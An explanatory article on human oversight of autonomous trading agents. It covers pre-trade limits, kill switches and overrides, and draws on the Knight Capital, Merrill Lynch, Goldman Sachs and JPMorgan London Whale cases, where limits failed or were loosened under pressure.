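# Human oversight of autonomous trading agents: fixed limits, operator overrides and safeguards removed under pressure

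## Trading agents, their limits and who can change them

A trading agent is a program that decides on orders to buy and sell securities and sends them to a market, with little or no human approval of each one. The simplest agents follow a fixed rule, such as buying a share when its price drops a set amount below its recent average. Others rely on machine learning, and some of the newest use large language models. Almost all professional trading involves some software. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the European Union's markets regulator, describes trading without algorithms as the exception. However, ESMA counts a trade as algorithmic even when the computer sets only its price or timing and a person approves it.

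Agents can send orders too fast for anyone to check each one. The US stock market regulator, the SEC (2010), gave the example of a malfunctioning algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Firms, brokers and exchanges therefore limit what an agent may buy, sell or lose. People can usually change those limits. An operator is anyone with authority over a running system, such as a trader, risk manager, engineer or exchange employee. Operators may be able to raise a limit or switch it off at runtime, while the system is trading. The outcomes of several costly episodes since 2012 depended partly on who had that power and how they used it.

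### The path of an order

Suppose an agent working for a fund decides to buy 8,000 shares that last traded at $40. The order's notional value, the full market value of its shares, is $320,000. Sending the whole order at once might push the price up, so a second program, the execution algorithm, splits it into sixteen orders of 500 shares and spreads them over an hour. Traders call the original the parent order and the pieces child orders. Each child order leaves the firm, usually passes through a broker that is a member of the exchange, and arrives at the exchange's matching engine, which pairs it with an order to sell. A pre-trade control is a check made before an order reaches the market, and it can be put in any of four places.

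The nearest place for a limit is inside the agent or its execution algorithm. ESMA recommends writing the strictest limits into the algorithm's code where possible, but a fault in the program can also disable the limits inside it.

A separate risk program avoids that. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade on their own account and found that many ran their pre-trade controls on an internal server. Their own gateways would block any order that breached a limit, whatever the agent had decided.

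The next set of limits sits with the broker. Some customers send orders through the broker's systems, while others use the broker's identity but connect directly to the exchange. Before 2010, some of those direct connections had no filter, which the industry called "naked" access. The SEC ended this with a rule that puts the limits under the broker's direct and exclusive control.

The exchange comes last, and it can apply one set of checks to every participant. Its limits have to be loose enough for the largest participant, and it sees only part of any one firm's trading. Nasdaq, for example, calculates a firm's risk exposure separately on each of its three US share markets, according to Nasdaq's *Equity Kill Switch Frequently Asked Questions* (2020), so a position spread across all three looks smaller on each than it is.

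### Kinds of limit

FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade association, describes common limits and recommends the same ones for conventional programs and artificial intelligence. The settings below are invented examples for an agent that trades one stock, priced at $40.

| Limit | Example setting | What it catches |
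|---|---|---|
| Order size | 10,000 shares per order | An order for 80,000 shares, with one zero too many |
| Position | 60,000 shares | A new order for 8,000 when the agent holds 45,000 and has unfilled buy orders for 10,000, since all of them together would make 63,000 |
| Price | Within 3% of the last price, so $38.80 to $41.20 | An order to buy at $44 |
| Rate of orders | 50 messages a second | 950 of the 1,000 new orders that a looping program sends in one second |
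| Repeated execution | 20 fills in a row without human intervention | A strategy that keeps buying; it stays off until an authorised person turns it on again |
| Daily loss | $75,000 | Further buying after 45,000 shares bought at $40 have fallen to $38, a loss of $90,000 |

The point at which a limit is applied affects which errors it can catch. If the agent asks for 80,000 shares by mistake, the execution algorithm will split this parent order into 160 child orders of 500 shares, and each will pass a 10,000-share check. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the parent order as well as the child orders, and to keep a running total in case the algorithm loops and sends more than the parent order called for.

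Unlike an order's size or price, which a program can check before sending the order, a daily loss builds up afterwards, as the market moves against shares the agent already owns. In the example, the loss reached $90,000 despite a $75,000 limit, because a price can jump past the level at which the limit takes effect. Blocking new orders at that point still leaves the agent holding the 45,000 shares. FIA groups daily loss limits with the credit controls that brokers monitor after trades, and recommends alerts early enough for the broker and customer to talk before the limit is breached.

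A different problem with price limits is that they go out of date. The exchange's version is the price band, a range outside which the exchange rejects orders. If bad news takes the share to $37 in a few seconds while the reference price is still $40, a 3% limit will reject the sale at $37 that would get the agent out of its position. FIA acknowledges that bands can become too narrow in stressed markets, and that some exchanges then widen them. So at least one kind of limit needs changing during trading, probably at the most hectic moment of the day.

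### Hard limits, soft limits and overrides

A hard limit blocks an action, and nobody at the point of use can override it while the system is running. A soft limit warns or blocks, but the person at the point of use can override it. An override is a decision to allow an action that a limit forbids, or to loosen or suspend the limit. If the agent's order-size limit were soft at 5,000 shares and hard at 10,000, an order for 8,000 would trigger a warning that a trader could dismiss, and an order for 80,000 would be blocked.

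Regulators use "hard" and "soft" in nearly this sense. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and large investment firms, distinguished soft blocks, which an individual trader can override, from hard blocks, which the trader cannot, in its *Final Notice* (2024) fining Citigroup's London trading arm. ESMA is stricter and does not count a block as hard if the trading desk can lift it on its own. It also says traders should not be able to get round a hard block by splitting the order into smaller ones. For soft blocks, it recommends that traders have to do something deliberate, such as retyping the order's details, to dismiss the warning.

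Soft limits assume that a person sees the warning. An autonomous agent may run with nobody there to see it, and if the agent can dismiss its own warnings, a soft limit only adds an entry to a log.

Whether a limit is "hard" also depends on who faces it and when. The trader cannot lift the 10,000-share limit, but a risk manager at another desk perhaps can. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) allows a firm to submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, if its risk managers verify it and a designated person authorises it. An engineer can raise the limit to 100,000 shares in the code overnight, and the next morning the trader is bound by the new limit just as strictly. The broker's limit still binds everyone at the firm, and the exchange's limit binds the broker.

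For this reason the label is not much use without a record of who can change each limit. The PRA (2018) expects firms to keep an inventory of their risk controls that lists each control's current setting, who has authority to change it, and any values that people may choose without authorisation. But seven years later the FCA found firms where the ownership of trading controls was poorly defined and undocumented, and at such a firm nobody can really say how hard a limit is.

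ESMA lists new thresholds and altered stop logic among the changes after which a firm should consider retesting its algorithm, which suggests making such changes slowly, with review, between trading sessions. But in the same briefing, ESMA also describes measuring the market impact of one's orders during a session and updating the limits accordingly as good practice. Neither recommendation distinguishes raising a limit from lowering it, although the two carry very different risks.

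### Stopping, tightening and loosening

An operator can stop the system at runtime, tighten a limit or loosen one. For example, the operator could tighten a position limit of 60,000 shares by cutting it to 50,000, or loosen it by raising it to 200,000, switching the check off or allowing a single blocked order.

A kill switch is a control that stops a system from trading and usually cancels its open orders. Definitions differ slightly. The European Commission requires only that a firm be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) accepts a mixture of switches and procedures, provided that a single decision is enough to withdraw the orders. The PRA adds that restarting must take manual intervention, and that firms must name the people who may do it. This is a sensible addition, because a restart loosens control over the agent by restoring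 everything the stop took away.

Some parties have more authority over a kill switch than others. CME Group, the large American derivatives operator, states in its *Kill Switch* documentation that the trading firm, the clearing firm that guarantees its trades, or the exchange can each activate one. FIA recommends that a trader not be able to override a kill switch that the broker has activated.

A mistaken stop, in which a limit blocks a harmless or useful action, usually costs less than a mistaken loosening. If a limit wrongly blocks the purchase of 8,000 shares and the price then rises by 50 cents, the fund misses a gain of $4,000. If an operator instead mistakes a run of correct warnings for false alarms and suspends the limits, the agent could buy $720 million of shares in two minutes at the pace of the SEC's example, and a 1% fall would then cost $7.2 million. The size of the blocked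 order limits the missed gain, while the loss after a loosening can grow until the next limit stops the agent, if there is one. A stop is also easier to reverse, because the agent can start again, whereas completed trades normally stand.

The frequency of mistakes matters as well as the cost of each one. With these figures, 1,800 mistaken stops cost as much as one mistaken loosening, and a badly set limit on a busy agent could cause that many in a short time.

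Stopping an agent can also cost the firm money. Suppose an agent buys $1 million of shares and is due to sell $1 million of index futures as a hedge. Once both trades are complete, market moves have little effect on the combined position. If a kill switch stops the agent between the two trades, the firm owns the shares without the hedge, and a 3% fall in their price costs it $30,000.

Citigroup's London arm lost far more than that in May 2018 on a trade that should have carried almost no risk. The PRA records that a client wanted to move its shares over from another bank, which required the firm to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. The staff who handled rejections saw only the purchase. They split it in two and got the first part, 2,000,000 shares with no price limit, into the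 closing auction. The second part was too late, and nobody noticed the rejected sale until the auction was over. The lone purchase pushed up the closing price, the price fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

People sent that order again, and the exchange's limit worked as designed. If both halves of the trade had stayed blocked, the client's transfer would have failed, but the firm would have held no unwanted shares. The damage came from releasing only one half. The firm's monitoring system did not link the two halves, and the trader had not told the staff that they were a pair.

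FIA (2013) made the related argument to the US futures regulator that a kill switch adds to the danger if it also blocks orders that would reduce risk. FIA had an interest in saying so, because its members include firms that would lose money from needless stops, but the hedge example supports the argument. FIA proposed a switch with separate settings for blocking new orders, cancelling open ones, and allowing only orders that close out a position. The last setting depends on good records, because a sale reduces risk only if the firm owns the shares. FIA concedes that firms trading through several channels struggle to get an accurate picture of their starting positions in time.

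Whether a change loosens or tightens a limit can be a misleading guide to its effect on risk. Loosening the price limit for the agent stuck with a falling share at $37 lets it reduce its risk. The same change would let a faulty agent sell at absurd prices, and an operator with a few seconds to decide may be unable to tell which kind of agent they are dealing with.

Much of the evidence on how people handle pressure to loosen limits comes from human traders and exchange staff rather than autonomous agents, but the limits they loosened and the pressure they were under are much the same as those an agent's operators face. For people who design trading agents, each episode raises the practical question of who may loosen which limit, when, and with whose consent.

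## Knight Capital, 2012: a position limit that could not stop orders

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because a faulty program kept sending orders for 45 minutes on the morning of August 1, 2012. Nobody at the firm loosened a limit that morning. The account where the positions built up had a position limit, but it could not block orders. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order that settled the case. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

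### The fault

The program, an order router named SMARS, received parent orders from Knight's other systems and sent child orders to exchanges and other trading venues until it had filled each parent. No person approved the child orders, so SMARS was a trading agent, though a simple one that followed fixed rules.

SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg. While Knight still used it, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the function once the order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where it could still run. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, if anything switched the function on, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was filled.

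Seven years later, Knight accidentally switched Power Peg on through a faulty software update. The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a program for retail investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. Orders for the program carried a flag, a yes-or-no marker that activated the new code. The same flag had once activated Power Peg, which Knight meant to delete when it installed the new code. Starting on July 27, staff installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

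On August 1, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. If a customer wanted 500 shares, that server would buy 500 and keep buying. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were filled but did not pass this to SMARS.

The faulty code handled only 212 customer orders, but it produced over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 per order, and traded more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. In another 74 it was short by about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. The trading was large enough to move prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%.

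### A $2 million limit and a $6.65 billion position

Knight had other controls, but most of them came before the point where the fault arose. Its customer interface, its order management system and its system for matching customers' orders internally all checked for errors before passing orders on to SMARS. The 212 orders had no errors when they passed those checks. The errors began inside SMARS, and Knight did not compare the orders leaving it with the orders that had entered. SMARS had a price limit of 9.5% from the best quoted price, but the limit did not cover orders like these, which arrived before the market opened and were bound for the opening auction.

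The unwanted shares went into an internal account called the 33 Account, which temporarily held several kinds of positions, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. Knight had given the account a gross position limit of $2 million. A gross position adds the value of shares owned to the value of shares sold short instead of offsetting one against the other. The final gross position was $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the limit.

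The $2 million limit on the 33 Account did not block orders or trigger warnings, so it worked only if a person remembered it. Knight's main monitoring screen, PMON, displayed positions after the trades had happened but did not display the limits, so a viewer had to know them already. PMON sent no automatic alerts, and in heavy trading it lagged and gave inaccurate figures. Senior staff did see a large position building up in the account when the market opened, but they could not quickly work out where it was coming from because the account collected positions from several sources.

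A limit connected to the router would have acted much sooner. Spread evenly over 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds, the position grew at this rate:

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.46 million per second

$2 million ÷ $2.46 million per second ≈ 0.8 seconds

The real pace must have varied, and orders already on their way to an exchange would still have gone through after the block. But even if the position had overshot to $5 million, a loss at Knight's actual rate, about 7% of its final position, would have been about $350,000.

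An automatic block at $2 million could have held up many customers needlessly, because SMARS carried 1% or more of all trading in listed US shares, and an account that collects leftovers from several systems might pass that figure on an ordinary busy day. Knight could have dealt with this by setting a higher limit. Even a $50 million limit would have taken effect after about 20 seconds at the average pace, with a loss of perhaps $3.5 million. One of the firm's trading groups already had strategies that stopped automatically when they breached their profit-and-loss limits.

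Knight also had a chance to catch the fault before it lost any money. From about 8:01 that morning, the missed installation caused an internal system to send e-mails that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they came in. The e-mails required no response, unlike the pop-up warnings that a Citigroup trader clicked through in 2022. Staff also did not use the e-mails to diagnose the problem after the market opened.

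### What the staff did

Knight's staff stepped in when the software failed, as people who argue for human control often say skilled operators can. The firm relied mainly on its technology team, which tried to find the problem while SMARS stayed connected to the market and kept sending orders. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Flagged orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg there too, spreading the problem beyond the eighth server.

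This was a reasonable guess, because the trouble had begun on the new program's first day and undoing the latest change is a standard way to deal with a software fault. The team identified the right change but undid it on the wrong servers.

Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever the cause, but a repair required a correct diagnosis. The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures for such incidents, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without that guidance, engineers had to weigh a fault they could not explain against the certain disruption of cutting off a large share of the firm's business.

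Better-prepared people would surely have done better, so Knight is weak evidence against human intervention in general. The slowness of human response is harder to fix. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so a team that understood the danger at once and took five minutes to agree on disconnecting would still have lost about $50 million. A working limit would have kept the loss to a few hundred thousand dollars. People are useful for deciding whether to restart a system, or for noticing a slow problem that no limit covers, but they cannot replace an automatic block on a router that adds over $2 million to a position every second.

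Making changes between trading sessions, as is usually advised, allows time for review, but that time helps only if someone does the review. Knight made its original mistake, missing a server, while installing the new code over several days before the program began, with no emergency under way. In the SEC's view, a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server and averted the whole event.

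Knight had also had a smaller accident in October 2011. One of its desks left test data in place after a weekend disaster drill and used it to generate automated quotes on Monday morning, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system to stop quoting after a trade, restricted it to market hours and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

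### The market access rule

For about a year before August 2012, US brokers had been legally required to prevent this kind of accident. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. The rule covers a broker's trading with its own money as well as its customers' orders. A broker must set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for itself in advance. Its systems must reject any order that would exceed the relevant threshold, looks like a duplicate, or has an unreasonable price or size.

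A control has to reject an excessive order before it reaches the market. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) ruled out systems that let such an order through and immediately try to cancel it, because the order might execute first. PMON could not have met this standard because it tracked positions only after trades had executed.

Suppose a broker sets a $5 million threshold for a customer who has already sent orders worth $4.8 million. If the customer sends another order for $400,000, the broker's system must reject it. The customer cannot override this, because only the broker may adjust the controls during the day, and it may not delegate that power even to an affiliated broker.

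The SEC staff accept that a broker may change a threshold after it has blocked orders, if the circumstances make this appropriate. The broker must follow its supervisory procedures and should record its reasons. The threshold is therefore a hard limit for the customer, but the broker can loosen it while the system is running. This arrangement makes sense when the two have different interests, since the broker may have to cover the customer's losses. It offers less protection when a broker trades for itself, because the firm can then raise its own limit.

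To make up for this, the rule requires the chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the accident, but it confirmed only that the firm had "processes" to comply. According to the SEC, the wording was an unintentional drafting error that the chief executive had not noticed.

Correct wording would hardly have helped, because the reviews behind the certificate had missed the danger. Knight's compliance department had led an assessment that mostly involved listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. The people involved did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order. Eight senior employees signed supporting certificates believing that Knight complied. An executive who is personally responsible has a reason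 to ask questions, but may still not know which ones to ask.

The SEC (2013) described the settlement as the first enforcement action under the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, a small fraction of its trading loss, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

### Limits too loose to bind

Merrill Lynch's limits could block orders, but the bank had set them so high that they rarely mattered. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), the bank caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014. In one stock that traded around 79,000 shares a day, Merrill allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares, about three months of normal trading.

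*Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a post on the legal blog SEC Actions, describes these limits as hard blocks and attributes many of the thresholds to senior managers of the business units. In the unit that handled institutional investors' share orders, the limit for most orders was $250 million.

One error that got through was in September 2012, when a trader who was supposed to spread a customer's order for 200,000 shares of Tyco over the day sent all of it for immediate execution. The price rose 4% in under two seconds. In another, in April 2013, the firm used the wrong algorithm for an order to sell 381,020 shares of the software company Qualys, and the price fell by more than 99%, also in under two seconds.

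After the investigation began, Merrill cut some of its highest limits from 25 million shares to 50,000. A 50,000-share limit would have blocked both orders if they had reached it before being split. The Tyco customer could still have traded as intended, because a program that spreads 200,000 shares over a day can send much smaller child orders. A tighter limit need not block more legitimate orders if the firm applies it to the right kind of order.

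Merrill periodically reviewed its controls and correctly concluded that they were functioning as expected. But as at Knight, the reviewers did not ask whether the controls could catch a realistic mistake. The managers also had little reason to ask, because a tight limit sometimes blocks a good order and annoys a customer, whereas a limit at 60 times a stock's daily volume almost never does. The high limit also spares everyone from requesting and recording overrides. In effect, the managers had loosened the limits for every order in advance.

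The SEC staff expect a broker to be able to explain why it chose a threshold and how it meaningfully limits the firm's exposure. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, recommends a more practical test in its *Market Access Rule* guidance. Firms should check whether their current settings would stop erroneous orders in different scenarios, such as a large order in a thinly traded stock. Merrill's 5-million-share limit would have failed that test.

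### Circuit breakers that an employee lifted

At Goldman Sachs, a limit did take effect during an accident, but an employee removed it. The SEC (2015) found that on August 20, 2013, a configuration error converted internal indications of possible trades in certain options into live orders, all priced at $1. Goldman sent about 16,000 of these orders to exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading began. Its circuit breakers blocked outgoing order messages above a certain rate, and the employee lifted several of these blocks.

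SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* reports that this happened repeatedly before the open and continued for two minutes after it. About 1.5 million options contracts then traded within minutes. Goldman faced a possible loss of $500 million, but exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices, and its final loss was about $38 million. Without those corrections, Goldman might have lost more than Knight did, and firms can't count on having their mistakes reversed.

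The employee worked in the unit that monitored the bank's trading systems. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that the employee believed they had the authority to lift the breakers, and that no one objected. Goldman had not properly circulated its policy on the breakers, and the staff responsible for them did not fully understand it. A high message rate can come from a fault or from a busy morning, so someone who knows only that a breaker has tripped cannot tell whether lifting it is safe. Requiring a second person to agree explicitly would at least have made someone look at the orders, and a brief look might have revealed the problem, since 16,000 of them were priced at exactly $1.

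Other limits at Goldman were too loose or too slow. Its price checks were much wider before the open than during regular hours, and the SEC found that the regular settings would have caught thousands of the orders. The bank also calculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes and had no automatic way to stop orders when it exceeded its capital threshold. At the average pace of Knight's router, a firm could build up a position of more than $4.4 billion in that time. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

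### The rule in 2026

The main requirements of the market access rule remain in force. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) proposes abolishing Rule 611, which is meant to stop trading venues from executing share orders at worse prices than those displayed elsewhere. Brokers that route orders for an exchange to comply with Rule 611 are currently exempt from most of the market access rule. The proposal would end this exemption but leave the rest of the market access rule unchanged. Gayed's *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026) reported in October that a senior SEC official expected Rule 611 to end in the first quarter of 2027.

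Brokers still have trouble complying. FINRA lists firms that set unreasonable thresholds, could not justify their thresholds, or left some order types out of their price checks. FINRA's earlier findings, *Market Access Controls*, describe bond-trading firms whose soft blocks warned about orders over a threshold but did not stop them. At one firm, a customer could enter one more order in breach of the limit before the hard block took effect.

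FINRA has also found firms without adequate procedures for changing thresholds during the day. Some did not require approval before a change, record the reason, or make sure temporary increases ended. It recommends a formal process for requesting and approving an increase, and regular reviews of any automatic controls that restore the old value. If a broker raises a customer's threshold from $5 million to $20 million for one busy afternoon and forgets to lower it, a faulty program could use the extra $15 million months later.

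## JPMorgan, 2012: risk limits raised while they were being breached

People, not an autonomous agent, made the trades that cost JPMorgan Chase at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The case is relevant because investigators published staff e-mails that show, step by step, how the bank raised its risk limits while breaching them. The fullest account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the staff of a US Senate subcommittee. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-96, Volume 1* (2013) contains the transcript of the subcommittee's public questioning of bank officials, including the trading unit's former head and its former head of market risk.

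The losses came from the Chief Investment Office, a unit that invested about $350 billion of deposits the bank had not lent out. A small team there, mostly in London, traded credit derivatives. In the basic contract, a buyer pays a regular fee, called the spread, and the seller compensates the buyer if a particular company defaults. Spreads widen when investors think defaults have become more likely. The bank had set up the portfolio as protection against a credit crisis, but by early 2012 its traders were also selling huge amounts of protection. The portfolio's notional value grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. Other traders noticed, and one member of the team became known as the London Whale.

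JPMorgan's staff had three months to understand what was happening, compared with 45 minutes for Knight's, so market speed does not explain why JPMorgan's limits failed.

### Value at risk

The main limit in the case was on value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio could lose over a set period, excluding the worst few outcomes. A one-day VaR at 95% confidence is the loss a portfolio should stay within on 95 days out of 100.

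Suppose an agent owns $10 million of shares, and a risk program checks how those shares moved on each of the last 100 trading days. If today's holding would have lost more than $200,000 on exactly five of those days, the holding's VaR is $200,000. The figure is the same whether the worst day would have cost $210,000 or $3 million.

Another method uses volatility, the typical size of a daily price move. If returns follow a bell curve, then:

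VaR at 95% ≈ 1.645 × daily volatility × value of the position

With a daily volatility of 1.2%, the $10 million holding has a VaR of about $197,000.

VaR is popular because it puts shares, bonds and derivatives on one scale. A limit on the number of shares can't do this, and it treats a stable stock the same as a volatile one. VaR's drawback is that somebody has to choose the model. A program would have needed only share counts and prices to check Knight's $2 million position limit, but checking a VaR limit also requires assumptions about which past days to use and how different investments move together, and reasonable people can disagree about those.

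### The limit gives way

In January 2012 JPMorgan had a VaR limit of $125 million for the whole bank and $95 million for its Chief Investment Office. The unit's growing credit positions pushed the bank over its limit on January 16, and it stayed over for four days. Under the bank's policy, a unit in breach had to reduce its exposure immediately unless the executives responsible for the limit granted an exemption.

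The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and other senior managers received an e-mail on January 20 that reported the breach and identified the unit's credit positions as the cause. It also mentioned a new VaR model, awaiting approval, that would cut the portfolio's measured risk by more than 40%.

The executives granted an exemption that raised the bank's limit to $140 million and the unit's to $105 million until the end of the month. Dimon replied to the request, "I approve." Setting an expiry date was better than many firms manage, as FINRA's findings about forgotten increases show. But the new model was supposed to arrive before the increase expired, and the traders, who did not have to shrink the position in the meantime, kept adding to it.

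By January 27 the unit's VaR was $132 million under the old model, above even the raised limit, and $66 million under the new one. On January 30 the bank's model reviewers approved the use of the new model, starting with the figures for January 27. This ended the breach without the unit selling any contracts.

JPMorgan's own task force on the losses, led by the executive Michael Cavanagh, later found some evidence that the reviewers had sped up their work under pressure from the unit, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook problems they could see. The unit lacked the historical data to test the model properly, and staff had to run it by copying and pasting data between spreadsheets. The reviewers asked for this process to be automated, but they approved the model before that happened.

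One of the spreadsheets measured changes in rates incorrectly, dividing each change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct calculation is 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%, and the mistaken one is 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. The task force thought this error had probably halved the volatility in the model and so lowered the VaR. The bank abandoned the model in May.

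At the end of January the temporary increase expired and the unit's limit went back to $95 million. That limit was now much looser than before, because the bank had switched to a model that produced risk figures half as large and had not lowered the limit to match.

### Why changing the measure raises the limit

The figures for January 27 show the effect. The last row is hypothetical and assumes the bank kept its old model and doubled the limit.

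| | Measured VaR | Limit | What the unit has to do, or may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | $132 million | $95 million | Cut its risk by 28% |
| New model | $66 million | $95 million | May increase its risk by 44% |
| Old model, doubled limit | $132 million | $190 million | May increase its risk by 44% |

The second and third rows permit exactly the same trades, at least if the unit grows all its positions in proportion. A VaR limit caps the size of a position at:

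largest position = VaR limit ÷ VaR per dollar of the position

Halving the measured risk has the same effect as doubling the limit. However, a request to double the unit's limit to $190 million during a breach would surely have met harder questions than a request to approve a better model. A new model is also a technical matter, so the decision goes to specialists, who judge whether the model is sound, not whether the bank wants to take more risk.

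The bank could have separated the two decisions by converting the limit on the day it changed the model:

$95 million × ($66 million ÷ $132 million) = $47.5 million

The unit would then still have been in breach by the same proportion. If its managers thought the old model was too cautious, they could have argued openly for a higher limit. The conversion is only approximate, because the ratio between two models' results can vary widely from one portfolio to another. The bank would have had to run both models side by side for a while to check that the ratio held, but that would have been a small effort compared with dealing with what happened.

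The same problem could easily arise with a trading agent. Many risk programs re-estimate volatility from recent prices. If a market goes quiet and estimated daily volatility falls from 2% to 1%, an agent with a fixed VaR limit may double its position without any operator changing the limit. If volatility then returns to 2%, the agent is at twice its limit and has to sell into a falling market alongside everyone else using a similar model. Fixing the volatility estimate between reviews would prevent this, but the agent would then be slow to cut its position when a market became more dangerous. A compromise is to let new data lower the permitted position automatically but require a person's approval to raise it.

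Outsiders also rely on these figures. In April the bank reported that the unit's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million. On May 10, after going back to the old model, it revised the figure to $129 million. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* noted concerns that the change in reporting may have left the bank's disclosures inadequate. An investor who saw only the April figure would have had no reason to think the unit was taking unusual risks.

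Loss limits also depend on measurement, and traders who can choose the prices used to value their positions can delay the point at which a limit takes effect. Credit derivatives often have no single market price, only a range between what buyers offer and what sellers ask. The traders had usually valued their positions near the middle of the range, but during the first quarter they moved towards whichever end made the losses look smaller. According to the Senate staff, a spreadsheet kept by one of the traders showed that by mid-March this had reduced the reported loss by $432 million. The bank later restated its first-quarter results, cutting pre-tax income by about $660 million.

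### More than 330 breaches

VaR was one of five kinds of limit on the unit, and the portfolio breached all five in the first three months of the year. The Senate staff counted more than 330 breaches of limits and advisory levels between January 1 and April 30, an average of about four a day over roughly 82 trading days. Breach notices were routine by spring, though much of the total must have come from limits that stayed in breach and were counted again each day.

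The most extreme breaches were of a credit-spread limit called CS01, which capped how much the unit could gain or lose if all credit spreads widened by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). The unit exceeded this limit by 100% in January and by 270% in early February. By mid-April the excess was over 1,000%, so the measured exposure was more than eleven times the limit.

Staff argued, with some justification, that CS01 was a poor measure for this portfolio. Suppose a bank has sold protection on safe companies, whose spread is 100 basis points, and loses $6 million for each basis point that spread widens. It has also bought protection on riskier companies, whose spread is 600 basis points, and gains $1 million for each basis point that spread widens. If both spreads widen by one basis point, the bank loses $5 million, so CS01 shows a large exposure. But riskier companies' spreads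 usually move further. If both spreads widen by a tenth, the bank loses $60 million on the first, which rises by 10 basis points, and gains $60 million on the second, which rises by 60, so it breaks even.

The bank had a separate limit, CSW10%, that addressed this objection by measuring the effect of a 10% widening, and the portfolio breached that one too. Even if CS01 was flawed, its rise from twice its limit to eleven times its limit was still informative. If the limit was bad, the bank should have promptly replaced it with a better one. Instead, the bank left it in place and let the traders ignore it for months, which probably made the other limits easier to ignore.

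A more direct warning came in late February, when the Comprehensive Risk Measure for the unit's portfolio came out at $6.3 billion. Banks use this measure to work out how much capital to hold against such portfolios. It estimates the loss that a portfolio should have only a one in a thousand chance of exceeding over a full year. A senior risk manager in the unit wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage", partly because they were two or three times the previous ones.

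A sudden jump can mean that a model has gone wrong or that the position has grown, and this position was on its way to tripling. The actual loss was at least $6.2 billion, almost the same as the estimate. The measure was meant to describe a nearly worst possible year rather than the likely result, so the close match does not make it an accurate forecast. If anything, a loss that large in the first year suggests that the estimate was too low.

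Within about a month, one model had halved the unit's measured risk and another had at least doubled it. Both models were open to dispute, but the bank approved the one that showed lower risk despite its known defects, while staff in the unit dismissed the one that showed higher risk before finding out why it did. The objections to the old VaR model, CS01 and the Comprehensive Risk Measure were each reasonable on their own, but they all supported carrying on.

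### A breach as the start of a conversation

JPMorgan held that a breach was meant to start a conversation about risk, not freeze trading. Many risk managers would agree. A VaR limit can be breached without any trading because markets have become more volatile, and an automatic freeze would then stop a firm from adjusting its positions when it most needs to. The bank's limits were soft, in the terms used here, so their usefulness depended on whether those conversations had any chance of working.

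The January discussion of the breach reached the chief executive within days, but it was about how to get the risk figure back under the limit. It would have been more useful to ask what the team had bought and sold since New Year, how much more it planned to add, and what it would cost to get out. According to the bank's task force, the traders estimated early in the year that closing 35% of the portfolio would cost a little more than $500 million. An executive who knew that might have hesitated to let the portfolio triple.

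The limits made such questions less likely because they applied to the Chief Investment Office as a whole, and none was specific to the credit portfolio or restricted its size. A notice that a $350 billion unit has exceeded its VaR limit by a few million dollars does not sound urgent. A limit on the portfolio's size could have triggered a notice that one small team had doubled its position in a month, which would have been harder to misunderstand.

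The traders could also keep buying and selling while people discussed the breaches, so anyone who wanted them to stop had to win the argument, and prolonging it was enough to let them continue. But the written policy required the unit to cut its risk at once unless it obtained an exemption. If the bank had enforced this, the traders would have had to argue for an exemption and would have wanted a quick answer.

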